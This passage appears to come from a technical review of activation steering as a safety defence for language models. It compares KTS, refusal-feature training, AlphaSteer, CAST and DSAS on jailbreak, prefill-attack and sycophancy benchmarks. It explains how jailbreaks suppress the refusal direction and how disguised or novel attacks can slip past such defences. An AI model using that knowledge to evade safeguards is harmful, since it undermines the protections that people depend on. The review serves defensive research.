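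Gating with Llama Guard 2 also removed more than half of the protection, although the classifier missed only 30% of the prompts. The KTS model's jailbreak ASR rose from 17.7% to 19.2%, compared with 20.4% without steering. Steering may have helped most on the prompts that the classifier didn't flag. This could happen if many of the "attacks" were, for example, questions about the model's feelings, which the GPT-3.5 grader could mark down but a safety classifier would be unlikely to flag. But the differences are about one percentage point and could be due to chance.

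With Llama Guard 2 as the gate, an operator could steer even the original model at −0.75 with no loss on MT-Bench. The paper reports no gated results for the prefill attack, where strong steering had the largest effect.

### Sycophancy

Another experiment tested whether KTS works for other vectors by steering the same KTS model against sycophancy. It used a version of TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer. This is a reasonable test of transfer because the KTS training vectors came from sentences about concepts such as crime and anger, not from answers to multiple-choice questions.

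| Model | *k* | Picks suggested answer (%) | Correct (%) | Correct, no suggestion (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 71 | 28 | 35 | 6.53 |
| Original | −1 | 41 | 37 | 37 | 6.45 |
| Original | −1.5 | 28 | 33 | 33 | 6.13 |
| Original + prompt | 0 | 56 | 34 | 34 | 6.45 |
| Original + prompt | −1 | 18 | 32 | 31 | 6.33 |
| Original + prompt | −1.5 | 9 | 23 | 24 | 6.10 |
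| KTS | 0 | 68 | 28 | 38 | 6.63 |
| KTS | −1 | 35 | 41 | 44 | 6.61 |
| KTS | −1.5 | 22 | 39 | 38 | 6.24 |

The prompt here tells the model to use its own judgment if the user suggests an answer.

With steering at −1, the KTS model picks the user's answer less often than the original model (35% against 41%) and the correct answer more often (41% against 37%). It also does better on every measure at −1.5. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a four-point gap could be luck, but the six-point gap in correct answers at −1.5 is less likely to be.

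With steering at −1.5, the original model loses 0.40 points on MT-Bench and the KTS model loses 0.39, so for this vector KTS did almost nothing to reduce the harm on ordinary questions. The KTS model's advantage is in accuracy on TruthfulQA.

A lower rate of picking the suggested answer isn't always an improvement. At −1.5, the original model picks the suggested answer 28% of the time and the correct one 33%, so it picks neither on at least 39% of questions. With the prompt and the vector together, it picks the user's answer only 9% of the time and is right 23% of the time. A model that ignored the suggestion would still agree with it sometimes, so this one seems to be avoiding whatever the user proposes, which is hardly better than agreeing with it.

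The paper's conclusion gives a 45% reduction in sycophancy for the KTS model. That number isn't in the paper's table, where the rates imply larger reductions. Steering the KTS model at −1 lowers its sycophancy rate to 49% below its own unsteered rate and 51% below the original model's. At −1.5, the reductions are 68% and 69%. Most of the effect comes from steering rather than KTS, since the same vector at −1 cuts the original model's rate by 42%.

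### The limits the authors set

Stickland and colleagues are more cautious about practical use than their abstract suggests. Even after KTS training, they consider steering a useful addition to LoRA fine-tuning, not a replacement for it, and they acknowledge that stronger steering still reduces general performance. They assume that steering changes the model's behaviour but not its knowledge, so removing dangerous information would take other methods. A developer could also use the technique to encourage any behaviour, good or bad.

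The paper's firmest warning is against using the method wherever avoiding failure is crucial. It puts the attack success rate of its best combination above 10%. The steered rank-1 DPO model does get below 10% on the paper's own jailbreak set, but no method in the paper brought the rate under 72% against the prefill attack.

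## Other ways to limit the side effects of steering

An operator can make steering less harmful by changing the model, changing the vector or steering less often. KTS changes the model, which requires a training run at the start, but the operator can then load new vectors without retraining. Most alternatives that leave the weights alone take less work at the start but need some fitting for each new behaviour.

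### Changing the model

Two other methods also alter hidden states during training, but not when the model is in use.

| Method | Vector in training | Vector in use | Training prompts | Target output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KTS | Many vectors, at random strengths | Yes | Harmless | The original model's token probabilities |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | Refusal direction removed on harmful prompts | No | Harmful and harmless | Refusals and helpful answers |
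| Preventative steering | One vector for an unwanted trait | No | Whatever the developer is fine-tuning on | The answers in that data |

Refusal feature adversarial training came out a few months after KTS. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) defines the refusal feature as a model's average hidden state on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Four quite different kinds of jailbreak all pushed hidden states in roughly the opposite direction, making those for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. When the researchers reset the component along the refusal feature to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

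They therefore removed the component during training, using

*h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h)*

where *r̂* is the refusal feature scaled to length 1, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without it. On Mistral-7B this cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 72.9% to 6.5%, compared with 15.3% for ordinary refusal training on the same data. MT-Bench slipped from 7.02 to 6.94. On Llama-3-8B, which was more robust to begin with, the same jailbreaks fell only from 7.1% to 5.5%, but an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request fell from 29.9% to 11.5%. Prompts that drew the model into another language or into slang could still get through.

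Yu and colleagues contrast their method with KTS by noting that they run the finished model without any intervention. This avoids the side effects of steering and leaves only those of training. It also gives up the flexibility of steering, because the developer has to train the model again if someone finds a new attack. Stickland and colleagues wanted to avoid that retraining.

Preventative steering addresses a different problem, which is that fine-tuning a model on new data may accidentally teach it a bad trait. The developer adds a vector for that trait during fine-tuning and removes the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training does less to build the trait into the weights.

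*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts more recent than its training data, which also tends to make a model hallucinate more. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Steering the model afterwards, until it hallucinated no more than before fine-tuning, cut that accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination just as much but left accuracy at 79%, with no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It is a much better option than steering afterwards for a developer who already plans to fine-tune and knows which trait to prevent, but it can't fix a problem discovered after release.

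The case for preventative steering rested on capability scores, so Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked refusals too. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination and raised the steering strength step by step. MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points within any one series of strengths. (The range they list for Llama-3.1-8B, 58.0% to 62.9%, is 4.9 points wide. It probably spans both of that model's series, which used different training data, so the two figures need not conflict.)

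Refusals changed much more. At the highest strength, the hallucination vector lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 61% to 22% on Llama, from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination, the trait the vector was made for, changed far less and stayed at 70% or above on all three models.

The change made the models safer, but much of it may have only reversed damage from fine-tuning. Without any vector, the models trained on hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on sycophancy data, so the fine-tuning had probably weakened their refusals. The sycophancy vector had less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, one safety benchmark didn't change, a second improved by 6 points, and compliance with the unsafe prompts in a third, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues call the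 sycophancy shifts small, which doesn't fit this 17-point rise. Each result comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues also steered only one layer, while the earlier work steered all of them, which may be why they suppressed hallucination so much less.

The method most similar to KTS is *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a substitute for the multilayer perceptron at the layer where steering takes place. The training has three aims: steering should still produce the intended change, it should leave other behaviour alone, and without steering the substitute should match the original. Existing steering methods then fit their vectors to the frozen substitute. The KTS loss has no counterpart to the first aim. On sets of harmful requests not used in training, STR cut the attack success rate of steered models from 42% to 14% on Gemma-3-4B and from 35% to 13% on Gemma-3-12B. These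 figures aren't comparable with the KTS results, because they measure a side effect of steering, whereas the KTS experiments used steering to stop attacks.

### Changing the vector

The penalty that KTS applies to the model can be applied to the vector instead. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps the weights fixed and looks for the additions *u* that maximise

*E[ R(x, y) ] − λ KL( π_u( · | x) ‖ π_ref( · | x) )*

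where *R* is a reward for the wanted behaviour, *π_u* the steered model, *π_ref* the original and *λ* the price of departing from it. The divergence runs in the same direction as in KTS. Over a whole answer, though, it depends on text that the steered model writes itself, which makes its gradient noisy, so the method substitutes an approximation. KTS avoids the difficulty by computing its loss on existing UltraChat conversations. On the other hand, the objective here is written for one prompt at a time, so the search seems to start again with each prompt, while KTS pays for its training once.

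AlphaSteer goes further and gives up the fixed vector. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the addition from the hidden state itself:

*h′ = h + kΔh*

Here *Δ* is a matrix, and the aim is for *Δh* to be almost zero when the prompt is benign and close to a refusal vector *r* when it is malicious. If the columns of a matrix *H_b* are hidden states from benign prompts, the first requirement is

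*ΔH_b = 0*

This holds when every row of *Δ* is orthogonal to every benign hidden state, which means that every row lies in the (left) null space of *H_b*.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers and all the benign ones lay along the first axis, such as (2, 0) and (3, 0). The first column of *Δ* must then be zero. If malicious prompts gave (2, 1) and the refusal vector were (−1, 2), the matrix would be

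| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying the matrix by (3, 0) gives (0, 0), so steering doesn't change the benign prompt. Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (−1, 2), the full refusal vector. A borderline prompt at (2, 0.5) gets half of that vector, and an attack disguised well enough to land on the first axis isn't steered at all.

In a real model, the benign states extend at least slightly in almost every direction, so an exact null space may not exist. Sheng and colleagues find the directions in which the benign states extend least, treat those as the null space, and restrict *Δ* to them. They then fit *Δ* by regression, with a penalty on its size, so that it sends malicious hidden states to *r*. The regression has a closed-form solution, so it needs no gradient descent.

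The evaluation used seven kinds of jailbreak applied to 100 harmful questions. The utility score averages compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous, a comparison of general answers, and scores on two maths tests.

| Model | Steering | Attacks blocked (%) | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed vector | 100 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 92 | 67.3 |
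| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed vector | 100 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 25 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fixed vector | 99 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98 | 62.4 |

KTS cut jailbreaks by 13% on its own, and these results look far better. Some of the gap must come from the vector, the strength or the attacks rather than from how each method protects harmless prompts, because the fixed vector already blocks nearly everything here, while the NYU group's vector barely reduced ordinary jailbreaks at any strength they tried. These experiments don't show what a KTS model would do with Sheng and colleagues' refusal vector.

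The utility results are more informative because they include harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a classifier is likely to flag by mistake. AlphaSteer lowered compliance with these questions by only 1 to 3 points, while the fixed vector lowered it from 92% to 4% on Llama. The KTS paper has no comparable test.

Goyal and Daumé (2026) warn in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that defences tuned on known jailbreaks, such as AlphaSteer, may not generalise to new ones. In the two-dimensional picture, a new attack can get past the defence if its activations fall where the regression had no training data.

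### Changing when to steer

Gating, which the NYU group tried with two classifiers, also appears in later methods. Conditional activation steering (CAST), from 2024, compares a prompt's hidden states with a stored pattern and steers only if the similarity passes a threshold, so its performance depends heavily on that threshold. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CAST scored zero on both maths benchmarks with all three models, apparently because it misclassified the maths problems as malicious prompts and made the models refuse them.

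Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a dial. Their method, DSAS, trains a small logistic classifier at each steered layer to tell unwanted text from neutral text. The classifier's output *g*, between 0 and 1, then scales the steering separately for every token. With an ordinary vector this amounts to

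*h′ = h + g(h)kv*

A token that scores 0.05 gets a twentieth of the vector, and one that scores 0.9 gets nearly all of it. A wrong score therefore changes the steering only in proportion to the error, whereas a gate that opens by mistake applies the full vector to the whole answer. The classifiers needed only 32 unwanted and 32 neutral sentences. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each classifier adds about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible.

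The DSAS paper compares DSAS with CAST and AlphaSteer at reducing toxicity. The comparison uses the strength for each method that minimises toxicity while keeping the drop in MMLU score within 3% and the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, within 5%. The figures are percentages of toxic output.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
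| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Fixed vector + DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

DSAS with a fixed vector performed best on all three models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, its margin over CAST was small, and DSAS did worse than CAST when combined with either of two other steering methods. AlphaSteer did worse than the plain fixed vector on two of the three models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to its matrix, which has millions of entries at each layer and can easily overfit a few dozen examples.

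This doesn't overturn AlphaSteer's results on jailbreaks, which are a different task. CAST is also better than its zeros in maths suggest, because it left MMLU unchanged on the 7B model in the toxicity test. Each of these comparisons comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and a conditional method is easy to set up badly.

AlphaSteer and DSAS both avoid KTS's long training run and leave the model's weights unchanged, so there is no risk of fine-tuning removing the model's refusals without anyone noticing. But the operator has to collect examples of the unwanted behaviour and fit something new for each new vector. AlphaSteer needs another regression, though it can reuse the calculation on benign prompts. DSAS needs a new set of small classifiers, which take so little computing time to train that an operator would need a great many vectors before KTS took less time overall.

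KTS has a clearer advantage when the steering should apply to every prompt, as with a change of tone. Adjusting the steering strength can't reduce the damage if every prompt needs full strength, so the only remaining option is to make the vector and the model better suited to each other. The approaches can also be combined: DSAS could set the steering strength for a KTS model, and the KTS training might reduce the harm when that strength is wrong.

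### Measuring the damage more broadly

Stickland and colleagues judged side effects mainly by MT-Bench score. The more recent *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduces SteerScope, a test suite with eleven measures of side effects, covering fluency, knowledge, maths, instruction following, bias, truthfulness, jailbreaks and needless refusals. The paper reports results for 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods include prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, but not KTS.

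The task was to work a given concept into answers to unrelated questions. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused larger side effects on average. The gap between steering and prompting was widest for the simplest vectors. On the 2B model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the score for relevance to the question by 0.11. A difference of averages, the type of vector used with KTS, raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. Some learned methods reached higher concept scores than prompting. One of these, A-PSR, raised the score by 1.30 on the 9B model, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

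An average over eleven measures depends on how much each one counts, so the researchers tried a million random weightings. With weights drawn evenly from all possible combinations, prompting was unbeaten more than 99.8% of the time. When a few measures carried most of the weight, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

In the KTS paper, by contrast, the cautious system prompts sharply reduced helpfulness. The two findings are compatible because the prompts differ. SteerScope's prompts instruct the model to mention a concept even if it seems out of place, and a model can do that and still answer the question. The KTS prompts describe the request or the user as suspicious, and the natural response is to refuse, which earns almost no credit on MT-Bench.

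The scoring differs as well. SteerScope's relevance judge rates only whether an answer is on topic, not its quality, and is given at most 128 tokens of it. SteerScope also gives higher scores to methods that change every answer, while a defence against jailbreaks should change very few. Its result is therefore a good reason to try a prompt before a vector when the aim is to alter style or content, but it is weak evidence that a prompt will stop attacks. A prompt's side effects also depend on its wording. The NYU group's prompt against sycophancy, which contained no accusation, lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.08 points.

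Testing for every side effect takes a lot of computation. To survey side effects among 67 behaviours, Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model and scored each one on every behaviour. They therefore looked for a way to predict side effects without steering. They learn from ordinary, unsteered text how a change at one layer affects a later layer, and train a simple detector for each behaviour at that later layer. To predict which behaviours a steering vector will increase or decrease, they estimate its effect on the later layer and apply the detectors to the result.

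For the major side effects that it flagged, the method predicted the right direction in 68% to 78% of cases. That is accurate enough to decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests. The study also found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusal. This is evidence against the common shortcut of treating a vector as safe if it points in a very different direction from the refusal vector.

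Refusal needs a separate test in any case. Goyal and Daumé found that vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless questions also made the models easier to jailbreak, while general scores mostly held. MT-Bench alone would not reveal this because it contains no attacks.
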